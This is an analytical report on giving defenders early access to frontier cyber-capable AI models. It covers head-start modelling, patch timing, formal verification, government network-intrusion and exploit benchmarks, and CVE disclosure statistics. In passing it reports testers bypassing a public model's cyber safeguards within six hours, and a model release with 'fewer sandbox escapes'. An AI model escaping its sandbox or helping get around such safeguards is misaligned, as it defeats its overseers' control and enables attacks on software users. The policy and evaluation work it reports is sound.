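Faster installation would help at least as much. If every machine had the patch within two weeks of its release, exposure would be about 4.6 weeks even if everyone got the model at the same time, slightly less than with a head start and slow installation. With both a head start and fast installation, it would fall to about 2.8 weeks. A program that gives Microsoft an early model but doesn't speed up hospitals' updates would therefore miss roughly half of the available gain.

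### What the game recommends

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, the developer weighs the defender's losses against its own losses from keeping the model private, which grow with every week of delay. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, in a game with two flaws, the best head start is 24 weeks. Compared with a release to everyone, that head start lowers the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27 and the defender's total losses by about a quarter.

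Waiting longer than 24 weeks would add little, because a 24-week window already achieves more than nine-tenths of the reduction in losses that would result if attackers never got the new model. With attackers permanently excluded, attack frequency would be 0.26.

When both sides in the game always have the same model, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34 as that model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, but the defender's losses hardly change. Both sides work faster, but installation takes as long as before, so an attacker who is ready earlier has more weeks to use the exploit. In the game, then, releasing a model to everyone leaves defenders roughly where they were, although some warnings about these models might suggest they would be much worse off.

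To test how much the recommendation depends on the estimated probabilities, the researchers varied them at random 150 times for each of four successive model releases, assuming a single flaw. Early release to defenders was the best option in 80 to 95 percent of the draws. It did best for Mythos Preview, where the median window was 12 weeks, and worst for the small step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, where it prevented only 14 percent of attacks. A developer that gives defenders early access to every minor update should therefore expect much less benefit from each one than Anthropic could expect from early access to Mythos Preview.

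### How much depends on the assumptions

The figure of 80 to 95 percent measures how often early access still comes out as the right policy despite disagreement among the estimators, not the probability that it is the right policy. The estimators were five copies of GPT-5.1. The researchers gave each a different role, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, and asked it to turn benchmark results into weekly chances of success. Copies of the same model may share mistakes, which would not show up as disagreement.

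The estimated chance of turning a patch into an exploit may be one such mistake. The panel's figure for Mythos Preview implies that this takes more than three weeks on average, while the paper's own introduction cites evidence that it now takes hours. This rate had the smallest effect on the results in the researchers' tests, but it limits what any head start can achieve. If even an attacker with an older model can turn a patch into an exploit within a week, that attacker is ready by about week 11, however long the developer waits. After that, defenders are protected only if they have installed the patch.

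The length of the window also depends on the cost of delay, for which no public data exist. The researchers chose a value from the range in which a limited window is best. Early release remained the best choice for Mythos at every value they examined, but the length of the window changed, so 168 days is not a finding about how long Anthropic should have waited.

The best window also depends on the number of flaws. It doubled from 12 to 24 weeks when the researchers added a second flaw, because each side can do only one thing a week. They stopped at three because the calculation grows too quickly, but real programs produce far more. According to *The Oracle's Gambit*, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release. Mozilla has many engineers who can work in parallel, so the result for two flaws does not simply scale up. But a volunteer who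 maintains the image library alone is much like the defender in the game, and would need well over ten weeks to deal with a pile of reports.

In some respects the game makes defense easier than it really is, because the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got with each flaw and choose what to patch first. Real defenders usually learn of an exploit when somebody uses it. The researchers argue that this advantage does not affect their main result, because the benefit comes from the difference in capability, not from the defender's knowledge. But the game also assumes that the attacker has no costs and wants only to do as much damage as possible, which makes the losses larger than they would be with a criminal who has to make money.

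For the debate about access, the game's biggest simplification is that it has only one defender, who always gets the model. It doesn't represent companies left out of every program, such as the printer's maker. The table of races gives an idea of how such a company would fare. While neither side has Mythos, the company would be exposed for 7.4 weeks, almost the same as the 7.6 weeks under a public release. It would also benefit whenever an admitted defender repaired a library it uses. Once attackers get the model and the company does not, its exposure rises to 10.4 weeks, the worst result in the table.

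The game also assumes that the attacker is exactly one model generation behind. If attackers can already match Mythos with open-weight models and their own experts, the window is zero from the start, whatever the developer announces. Saxe's objection is similar but goes further, because attackers who get in with stolen passwords do not need to race defenders at all. The game cannot determine how far behind attackers really are, so that has to be measured.

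Finally, the game has no option to release the new model with safeguards. The public gets either the full model or nothing new. If safeguards held attackers to the pace of the older model without slowing defenders, every defender would face 5.0 weeks of exposure, which only the admitted defender gets in the game. Exposure would be 7.6 weeks for everyone if attackers could easily get around the safeguards. Anthropic now sells the public the same underlying model that approved defenders use, so the case for its programs depends on how privileged access compares with a safeguarded public release, which the game does not cover.

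### When the window closes early

In the game, W is the week the attacker gets the new model, and only the developer chooses it. In reality, a thief, a dishonest employee or a competitor can end the window sooner. If the developer plans a 24-week window but the model leaks in week 8, defenders get only 8 weeks. A competitor's public release of an equally capable model has the same effect.

The weekly chances show how much of the benefit survives. An attacker who starts with Opus 4.6 and switches to Mythos partway through is ready, on average, in the following week:

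| Attacker gets Mythos | Exploit ready | Delay compared with a release to all |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Week 7.1 | None |
| After 2 weeks | Week 7.7 | 0.6 weeks |
| After 4 weeks | Week 8.4 | 1.3 weeks |
| After 8 weeks | Week 9.6 | 2.5 weeks |
| After 12 weeks | Week 10.4 | 3.4 weeks |
| After 24 weeks | Week 11.5 | 4.4 weeks |
| Never | Week 11.7 | 4.6 weeks |

The defender's patch ships in week 10.2 on average, so the head start has to last about 11 weeks for the patch to usually come first. *Asymmetry by Design* suggested a standard of 90 days, which would be just long enough. Google's head start with Gemini 4 Carbon lasted less than two weeks, which is too short. Even if Carbon were as large an advance as Mythos Preview, a two-week head start would delay attackers by only about four days.

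Anthropic's Glasswing began giving defenders a head start in April 2026, and Fable 5 brought a filtered Mythos model to the public in June. The head start continued after that release if the filters kept attackers from using the model's cyber skills. If attackers could get around the filters, it ended after 8 to 12 weeks, about when defenders would have begun to come out ahead.

A developer that expects a rival to release a comparable model in week 10 has no reason to wait longer than that, because further delay would lose revenue without holding attackers back. If the rival's release is only two or three weeks away, the protection may not be worth the cost of delay, and a developer that considers only its own payoff would release at once. Several developers with comparable models could preserve the defenders' head start by agreeing on its length, since it ends when the first of them releases.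 The researchers list competition between developers as a subject for later work.

A theft is harder to respond to than a rival's release. In the game, which has only one attacker, the developer should release a stolen model to everyone, because withholding it then only hurts defenders. But a real thief may keep the model private, and a public release would then give it to every other attacker too. It may be better to admit many more defenders quickly, which would require approving them faster than the two or three weeks that Anthropic's higher tier now takes.

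### When a gain lasts

Both models treat the stock of flaws as fixed, but programmers keep adding flaws as they write new code. Suppose a company's software contains 1,000 flaws, its programmers add 100 a year, and its security team removes a tenth of the stock each year. The total stays at 1,000. If the team works twice as fast for six months because of a head start, it removes about 50 extra flaws. When it returns to its old pace, programmers add flaws faster than the team removes them, and the total slowly climbs back to 1,000. If the team works twice as fast permanently, the total settles at 500.

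The lasting improvement in this example comes from the better tool, which defenders keep after the window ends. The window also gives them a chance to reach old flaws before attackers with the same tool do. Garfinkel and Dafoe set a demanding condition for a decisive shift towards defense. Defenders must be able to find the large majority of flaws in their systems, and do so faster than new ones appear. AI models that write code could make this easier or harder, depending on whether they introduce fewer flaws than the programmers they replace and on how much more code they produce.

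A more ambitious approach, called formal verification, is to prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. Someone states mathematically what the program must never do, then writes a proof that it never does. A small program called a proof checker confirms every step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. This work used to take experts years, which was too long for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

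The project started from existing fuzz tests, which try a random sample of inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 of these tests, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes can make the program crash or break its memory protections. The work took a few weeks. If the image library lacked its length check, the claim would be false, and Claude would have to repair the library before it could complete the proof.

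Claude found and fixed hundreds of such errors that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report. One was a buffer overflow, the same kind of mistake as the caption bug, in libexpat, a widely used library that reads structured text files. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, too many for any human team to write or read.

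After defenders patch a library, a stronger AI model may find another overflow in it, and the race starts again. If they instead prove that the library has no overflows of a certain kind, no model can find one, however capable it is. This protection outlasts the defenders' head start, and neither a leak nor a rival's release can undo it. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues on these grounds that security may stop depending on a race to patch the next flaw. Galois sells verification services, and the October proofs support only part of that claim.

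They cover only programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few hospital computers use. They also assume that the program does one thing at a time, which most large applications do not, and OpenNET notes that they do not cover hardware faults. The restriction to RISC-V may not last long. On October 30, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof for an entire Linux program on x86, the processor type in most PCs and servers. Leip describes x86 as notably harder to model than RISC-V, and the proof covers only one program so far.

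Someone must also decide what to prove. "Never crashes" is easy to state and applies to almost any library, but "never shows a patient's scan to the wrong doctor" requires a precise definition of the right doctor, and an error in that definition makes the proof worthless. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to writing these specifications and choosing the right assumptions. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) is optimistic about the method but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. An attacker who can no longer overflow the image library's memory will look for mistakes that the specification doesn't rule out.

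For now, small and widely shared code is the most promising target for formal verification. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay from April 2026, recommends starting with popular programs of fewer than 200,000 lines and making concrete plans to get the verified versions adopted. Adoption would still involve the nine weeks of installation, and each later change to the code needs a new proof.

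Defenders may not need privileged access for much of this work. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, asked Opus 5.5, a model on general release, to formalize one of the company's software packages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs. A proof that a library handles memory safely is of little direct use to an attacker, apart from the bugs found while producing it. If public models can write such proofs, defenders would gain most durably from wide access to those models and help with installing the results, while a head start would mainly protect the large body of older software that nobody has verified yet.

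## Controlled tests of how far restricted models lead

*The Oracle's Gambit* assumed that defenders are one model generation ahead of attackers. Testers measure the real lead by giving restricted, public and open-weight models the same tasks. Their results mostly show what a model can do, which can be much more than a member of the public can get it to do despite its safeguards.

### Breaking into a simulated network

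The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Each exercise covers only a few skills, while a real intrusion combines dozens of steps. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to gain full control of it. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

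This network had no security staff and lacked common defensive tools. AISI had built in a route for the attacker, and the test did not penalize models for setting off alarms. The result therefore applies to small, poorly protected networks, which a hospital may have, but not to a network like Microsoft's.

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public in April, soon matched the early version of Mythos Preview that AISI had tested, also finishing the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported the two models as equals. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Glasswing members received the newer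 version, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), so some of the people who saw no gap between Mythos and GPT-5.5 were judging Mythos by the early version.

By late July, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, and the most capable did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its US government counterpart, CAISI.

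For its newest test, AISI built a harder network called Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls and no planted route in, and experts reviewed its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their cyber safeguards switched off, both Astra models broke in every time they completed a run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs at a median cost of about $168, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 runs at $429. Both models tested hypotheses and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

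Zero Energy had automatic security controls but, again, no security team watching. A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they started with roughly the access an attacker would have after first breaking in. AISI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

Even so, OpenAI's models went from failing every attempt to succeeding in every completed run within a few months. Whoever is one generation ahead may therefore have an ability that others lack entirely. AISI has not yet tested other developers' models on Zero Energy, so the result does not show how GPT-6.2 Astra compares with Mythos 5.2 or Gemini 4.

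### Turning a known flaw into an exploit

Mythos Preview had a clearer lead in writing exploits. Lee and Brumley's *ExploitBench* (2026) gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages, along with the patch for each. The model must turn each flaw into an attack while the browser's normal protections are on. This task is the N-day problem from the patch gap. The benchmark awards points for 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's instructions.

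*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) collects CAISI's scores for four of the models below. The score for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, comes from the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Access | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7 | Glasswing members | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | Public | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28 | Public | 38.1 |
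| Kimi K3 | July 16 | Open-weight | 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16 | Open-weight | 21.4 |

The joint assessment gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24, so differences of two or three points mean little.

The most important difference, which the averages do not show, is that Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws in Lee and Brumley's main test, while none of the eight public models did so on any. Only GPT-5.5 came close, on one flaw. A partial exploit can save an expert some work, but someone who cannot finish it cannot use it to break into the browser. For unskilled attackers, the gap is therefore much larger than the averages of 57 and 41 suggest.

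Some comparisons exaggerate the gap. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) reports scores of 91.1 percent for Mythos Preview and 58.6 percent for GPT-5.5, but only on the 21 ExploitBench flaws that Mythos had already fully exploited at least once. Excluding the flaws that Mythos had never fully exploited raises its score.

*ExploitGym* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers more software, with 898 flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. The model gets a description of a flaw and two hours to exploit it. It succeeds if it uses that flaw to read a secret that only an attacker running code on the machine could reach. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 120.

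The researchers told Epoch AI that they expect only 60 to 70 percent of the 898 flaws to be exploitable in this way. If the true figure is 65 percent, Mythos solved about 27 percent of the possible tasks and GPT-5.5 about 21 percent. The researchers got these results with standard defenses turned off, and success rates fell substantially when they turned them on. Mythos led on both benchmarks, but by much less on ExploitGym, where GPT-5.5 could exploit more of the flaws.

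Later Mythos models kept a lead over Anthropic's other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September release reports that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 on both benchmarks. By then, however, the same underlying model was already available to the public as Fable 5.1, with stricter safeguards.

### How many months ahead

Converting scores into time makes them more useful for judging a head start. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both came out in April, so the difference suggests that Mythos led GPT-5.5, the best public model, by about four months. The intervals overlap, so the true lead could be close to zero or nearly a year.

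AISI measures how far an open-weight model lags by finding the older closed model that performs about as well and counting the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 four months behind on short exercises and just under seven months behind on The Last Ones. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports a lag of 5.7 months for the earlier GLM-5. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones in July, about as many as Opus 4.6 had five months earlier.

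In February 2026, AISI estimated from short exercises that the length of task a model can reliably complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can handle tasks about two to three times as long.

The usual lag of open-weight models, four to seven months, cannot simply be applied to Mythos Preview. AISI measured it against models released up to February 2026 and warns that it does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump in April. If they keep following the old trend, they will take 11 to 14 months to match Mythos, because Mythos was seven months ahead of that trend and the usual lag comes on top.

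| Mythos Preview compared with | Basis | Estimated lead |
|---|---|---|
| Public closed models, simulated network | Public models matched the Glasswing version by late July | At most 3.5 months |
| Public closed models, mostly exploits | Seven months ahead of trend, against three for GPT-5.5 | About 4 months |
| Open-weight models, observed | Kimi K3 was still clearly behind on July 16 | More than 3 months |
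| Open-weight models, projected | Seven months ahead of trend, plus a lag of four to seven | 11 to 14 months |

Under this projection, open-weight models would reach the level of Mythos Preview between March and June 2027. Using Epoch AI's full interval widens the estimate of the lead to 7–20 months. Faster progress in open-weight models would shorten the lead.

Some evidence suggests faster progress. In August the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. In Z.ai's own tests on ExploitBench, it trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It beat both on CyberGym, where a model must make a program crash through a known flaw. The CyberGym result is weak evidence of a lead because the best models already score close to the maximum. Fable 5's public filters would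 also have lowered its scores if Z.ai tested it with them on. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, so attackers did not get it immediately.

In the game, defenders needed a lead of roughly 11 weeks for their patch to usually come first. The estimated leads over open-weight models and over GPT-5.5 are both longer than that, though the estimate for GPT-5.5 is uncertain enough that the true lead may have been shorter than 11 weeks. The lead that matters depends on which models attackers can use for attacks.

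Open-weight models do little to stop attackers. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits in the joint assessment, and GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. About 70 DeepSeek attempts would therefore cost as much as one with Opus, but they are of little use if the model gets stuck at the same step each time. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says attackers already combine cheap open models with hacking software, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

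Attackers who use a public closed model must first get around its safeguards. The Decoder reported that AISI took six hours to develop a method that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked. Anthropic reported no comparably severe failure for Fable 5.1 as of September. In April, defenders' lead over attackers with a method like AISI's was the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Their lead over other attackers was the gap between Mythos Preview and open-weight models, which was larger.

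### Whether smaller models find the same flaws

Another objection, which exploit scores do not settle, is that public models could already find the flaws that made Mythos famous. According to Epoch AI, the security startup AISLE reports that some small open-weight models could spot several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If so, restricting Mythos did not keep attackers from finding such flaws.

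But AISLE was working with published flaws, so it knew where they were. Recognizing a flaw in code already picked out for inspection is much easier than searching a whole program for it. Suppose the image library has 1,000 functions, and the caption bug is in one of them. A small model recognizes the bug 90 percent of the time when shown the right function, but also raises a false alarm on 5 percent of safe functions. If it searches the whole library, it will probably find the bug, along with about 50 false alarms. If each false alarm takes two hours to check, a maintainer would spend about 100 hours on them. With a model whose false alarm rate was 0.5 percent, the maintainer would spend about 10.

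A test that uses only code with known flaws would not reveal this difference, because a model that called every function dangerous would get a perfect score. A fair replication therefore has to include safe code, give the models the same tools, and count the false alarms and the cost of the search.

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) makes the comparison more systematic by turning six of the flaws linked to Mythos into a repeatable test. It runs the models inside the same scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, so that no model scores higher just because it has better tools. But the test uses only flaws linked to Mythos, so it cannot show which flaws other models find and Mythos misses.

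A test on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, supports the skeptics. Its maintainers had already run several AI scanners on the code. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems the earlier tools could not. This is a fair test of what Mythos adds to well-checked code, but a poor guide to how it would perform on code that nobody has scanned.

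Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It thinks Mythos mainly improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious, partly because it can write an exploit to check its own reports. This helps overloaded maintainers, but it is a much smaller advantage than being able to find flaws nobody else could.

The newer models may have improved more. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 is better at finding vulnerabilities. But since Fable 5.1, Anthropic has also let the general public use its strongest model to find vulnerabilities in source code. Approved defenders still have more freedom to write exploits.

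### When defenders must keep the service running

Nearly all of these tests measure attack skills. Only one benchmark in Epoch AI's index focuses explicitly on defense, and it tests whether models can write rules for detecting intruders. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a defender can repair a system in use.

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested attack and defense together in 23 matches between two teams of AI agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4. Each team had an identical vulnerable machine to protect. On each team, one agent had full control of the team's machine and tried to patch it, while the other tried to break into the opponent's machine, knowing only its network address. Each match lasted 15 minutes, and teams lost points when their services went down.

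With two teams in each match, the researchers had 46 results for each task:

| What counted as success | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defense: patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defense: patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defense: did both and had no intruder | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders appeared to have a clear advantage until the researchers also required them to keep their services running. They then succeeded slightly less often than attackers, though the difference was not statistically significant. Some defending agents had changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote logins, and broken a working service. The hospital would have the same problem if a patch closed the caption bug but took the scan archive offline.

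The study does not show that attack and defense are equally hard. With only 46 teams, the attackers' success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 percentage points lower to 22 points higher than that of defenders who kept services running. The 15-minute limit probably hurt attackers, who had more steps to complete. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. Defenders could patch immediately, without the tests and approvals a hospital would need. Sonnet 4 is also much weaker than the models AISI tested in 2026.

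Both sides had the same model, so the contest resembles releasing a model to everyone. Repeating it with an older model for the attackers would come closer to testing privileged access. It would also be useful to test whether defenders with a stronger model break fewer services, because broken services erased most of their apparent advantage.

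## What the public record shows since Project Glasswing

Researchers can use the public list of vulnerabilities to see whether access has helped defenders of software in everyday use, whereas benchmarks measure models on software that testers have prepared. Each entry in the list, called a CVE, gives a date, a product and usually a severity rating. Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, used the list to compare companies that got Mythos Preview in April 2026 with companies that could not get it.

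### Comparing firms with and without access

Mosk used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at firms without access from the change at firms with access over the same months. Simply counting flaws before and after April would mislead, because public models also improved in 2026 and more people looked for bugs.

Suppose a Glasswing firm went from 20 published flaws a month to 60, while a firm without access went from 10 to 15, an increase of half. If the Glasswing firm's count would also have grown by half without access, it would have reached 30, so access doubled it. This estimate is only as reliable as the assumption that both counts would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

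Mosk assembled 177,104 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026, nearly all of them CVEs, and assigned each to the firms whose products it affects. The group with access has 13 firms: the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic barred from all its models in September 2025. A second comparison uses 26 large firms from outside China, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe, and stops in May 2026 because some of them may have gained access when Glasswing expanded in June.

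The Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms in the six months after the launch. Before the launch, they published an average of 29 flaws per firm each month, and that rose by an estimated 36 or so relative to the Chinese firms.

If these firms had already been pulling away before April, the estimated effect of Mythos would reflect an older trend. Mosk checked this with an event study, which estimates the gap separately for each month. From October to January, the gap fluctuated but was not statistically significantly different from February's. It opened in March, when the partners were already trying out Mythos, and was widest from June onward. Mosk also ran a placebo test using a launch date one year earlier, in April 2025, and found no effect, as it should.

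| Comparison | Change in disclosures | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms, to September 2026 | +119% | +46% to +228% |
| Chinese firms, allowing Glasswing firms their own long-term trend | +99% | +32% to +199% |
| Chinese firms, separating out the period since Claude Opus 4.6 | +63% | +3% to +158% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 | +40% | −5% to +107% |
| Chinese firms, placebo launch in April 2025 | −3% | −21% to +18% |

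The ranges are based on Mosk's standard errors, which may be too small because only 13 firms had access. A test designed for so few firms widens the first range only slightly, to between 40 and 240 percent. No single company accounts for the result, and the estimate is still a doubling when Google is excluded.

The two smaller estimates in the table matter most for the choice between privileged access and public release. Opus 4.6 was on general release from February, though not in China. When Mosk allowed for a separate change from that month, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by 57 percent relative to the Chinese firms before Mythos added a further 63 percent. Some of the headline figure is therefore probably due to Opus 4.6, which was available in most of the world.

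The comparison with the 26 non-Chinese firms comes closest to isolating what early access added, because those firms could also use public models. The estimated effect is 40 percent, but the uncertainty range includes no effect. The estimate also covers only the first two months of access, when the gap with the Chinese firms was also modest, at roughly 27 percent in the first month and 68 percent in the second. The large effect appears from June onward, when GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 were already public and Chinese firms could officially use neither. The effect in those later months may therefore reflect access to American models in general as much as early access to Mythos.

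### Weak points in the comparison

Anthropic chose very large software makers as its partners. These companies have big security teams and might have reacted to better AI tools faster than other firms anyway. The Chinese group is quite different, with five companies, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, accounting for about two thirds of its flaws.

Outsiders also publish many of the flaws in Chinese products, often through a service called VulDB. It issued 172 CVE numbers for these products in April but only 18 in July, and a drop like that makes the Glasswing firms look better by comparison. Still, the Chinese firms' total rose from 157 to 193 a month after the launch, and Mosk found no sign that China had tightened its rules on reporting flaws.

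Another problem is that the comparison group of 26 non-Chinese firms includes Cloudflare, which had the model, and this makes the effect look too small. Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for millions of websites. Its *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) reports that its engineers had run Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its code repositories by mid-May. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organizations at the launch without naming them, so more firms in the group may have had the model.

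Cloudflare is an example of how few of the bugs it finds a company may disclose. According to Anthropic, it had found 2,000 bugs by May, 400 of them serious. Yet in Mosk's data it published no CVEs in April or May and about one a month over the summer. Cloudflare runs much of its software on its own machines and can fix flaws there without asking customers to install anything, so it has little reason to publish them.

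Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, groups many bugs under a single CVE, so its CVE count understates how many it has fixed. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that three CVEs for Firefox 150 cover 316 separate bugs. The Linux developers, by contrast, give CVEs to thousands of routine bug fixes. These habits matter less when someone compares a firm with itself over time, as in Mosk's method, than when someone adds up the whole CVE list.

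### Which flaws the firms published, and who found them

Mosk found the largest increase among high-impact flaws, which rose about two and a half times. This matters because more trivial bugs would raise the count without making anyone safer. Flaws that an attacker can use over the network without a password roughly doubled. Complex mistakes such as missing permission checks, which a crash cannot confirm, also roughly doubled, so Mythos evidently found more than memory errors like the caption bug.

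The firms seem to have been publishing newly discovered flaws rather than a backlog of old reports. A company reserves a CVE number before it publishes a flaw, and the median wait between the two fell from 75 days to 22. Flaws that had waited more than three months did not increase. This is decent evidence, although a company may reserve the number only once its fix is nearly ready, long after finding the flaw.

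The names of the finders complicate the picture:

| Finder | Flaws per Glasswing firm each month, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own team | 4 | 32 |
| Outsiders | 18 | 54 |
| Nobody named | 7 | 30 |

Finds by the firms' own teams grew fastest, rising eightfold, and are the most direct sign of Mythos's effect in the data. But they account for only about a third of the extra flaws, or two fifths if Mosk counts unsigned entries in a firm's own advisories as internal finds. Outsiders contributed more, and although some of them worked for other Glasswing members or for Anthropic, independent researchers had to use public models. So a good part of the growth might have happened without any privileged access.

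Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' products reported 57 percent fewer flaws in those products than expected, judging by researchers without that specialty. They reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code, and were as likely as before to be active in a given month. The most natural explanation is that they moved away from code where they now competed with Mythos, perhaps encouraged by changes in bug bounties.

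If so, companies outside the program benefited from it. A researcher who used to search Windows may now look at the printer's software. The gain is small, though. Among researchers who did most of their work on Glasswing products, the estimated drop is about one flaw per person every two years. The 57 percent estimate has a range of 7 to 80 percent, and Mosk warns that part of the decline may have begun in 2025. Newcomers more than made up for the decline at the Glasswing firms, where the number of flaws found only by people with no 2024 credit quadrupled.

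### The rise went far beyond the partners

Epoch AI (2026) counted the flaws rated high or critical that 21 major software and hardware organizations published. The organizations published about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Before the Mythos announcement, their monthly record was about 490. Many of the 21 are Glasswing members, so this count overlaps with Mosk's, but Epoch's has no comparison group.

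The full list of CVEs has grown as well. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) shows 17,223 entries for November 2026, compared with a monthly average of about 4,000 in 2025. Project Glasswing, with twelve launch partners and about 200 later or unnamed members, can't account for all of that growth. Oracle, which was not a launch partner, went from 28 flaws a month before April to 719 between June and September, more than Microsoft or Google. It may have joined in the June expansion or used other models, but the public record doesn't show which.

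Some of the growth in published CVEs has nothing to do with AI. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* finds that publication had already sped up in October 2022, before language models were useful for this work. It also notes that hundreds of organizations issue CVEs, each using its own criteria.

### What attackers did with the extra flaws

Attackers can learn where to look from each published flaw. If the extra disclosures had mainly helped them carry out N-day attacks, the Glasswing firms' customers could have ended up worse off. Mosk tested for this using two catalogs of flaws known to have been exploited in real attacks, one from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and one from the security firm VulnCheck.

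| Share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers used | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month of publication | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points from 1.6%, not significant |
| Within three months | Down 0.8 points from 1.7%, not significant | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| By the day of publication (zero-days) | Down 0.8 points from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% |

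In relative terms, the zero-day share fell by about 70 percent in one comparison and 60 percent in the other, but the margins of error are wide. The fall of 0.9 percentage points within a month, for example, could be anything from 0.1 to 1.8. Mosk calls the decline suggestive rather than established.

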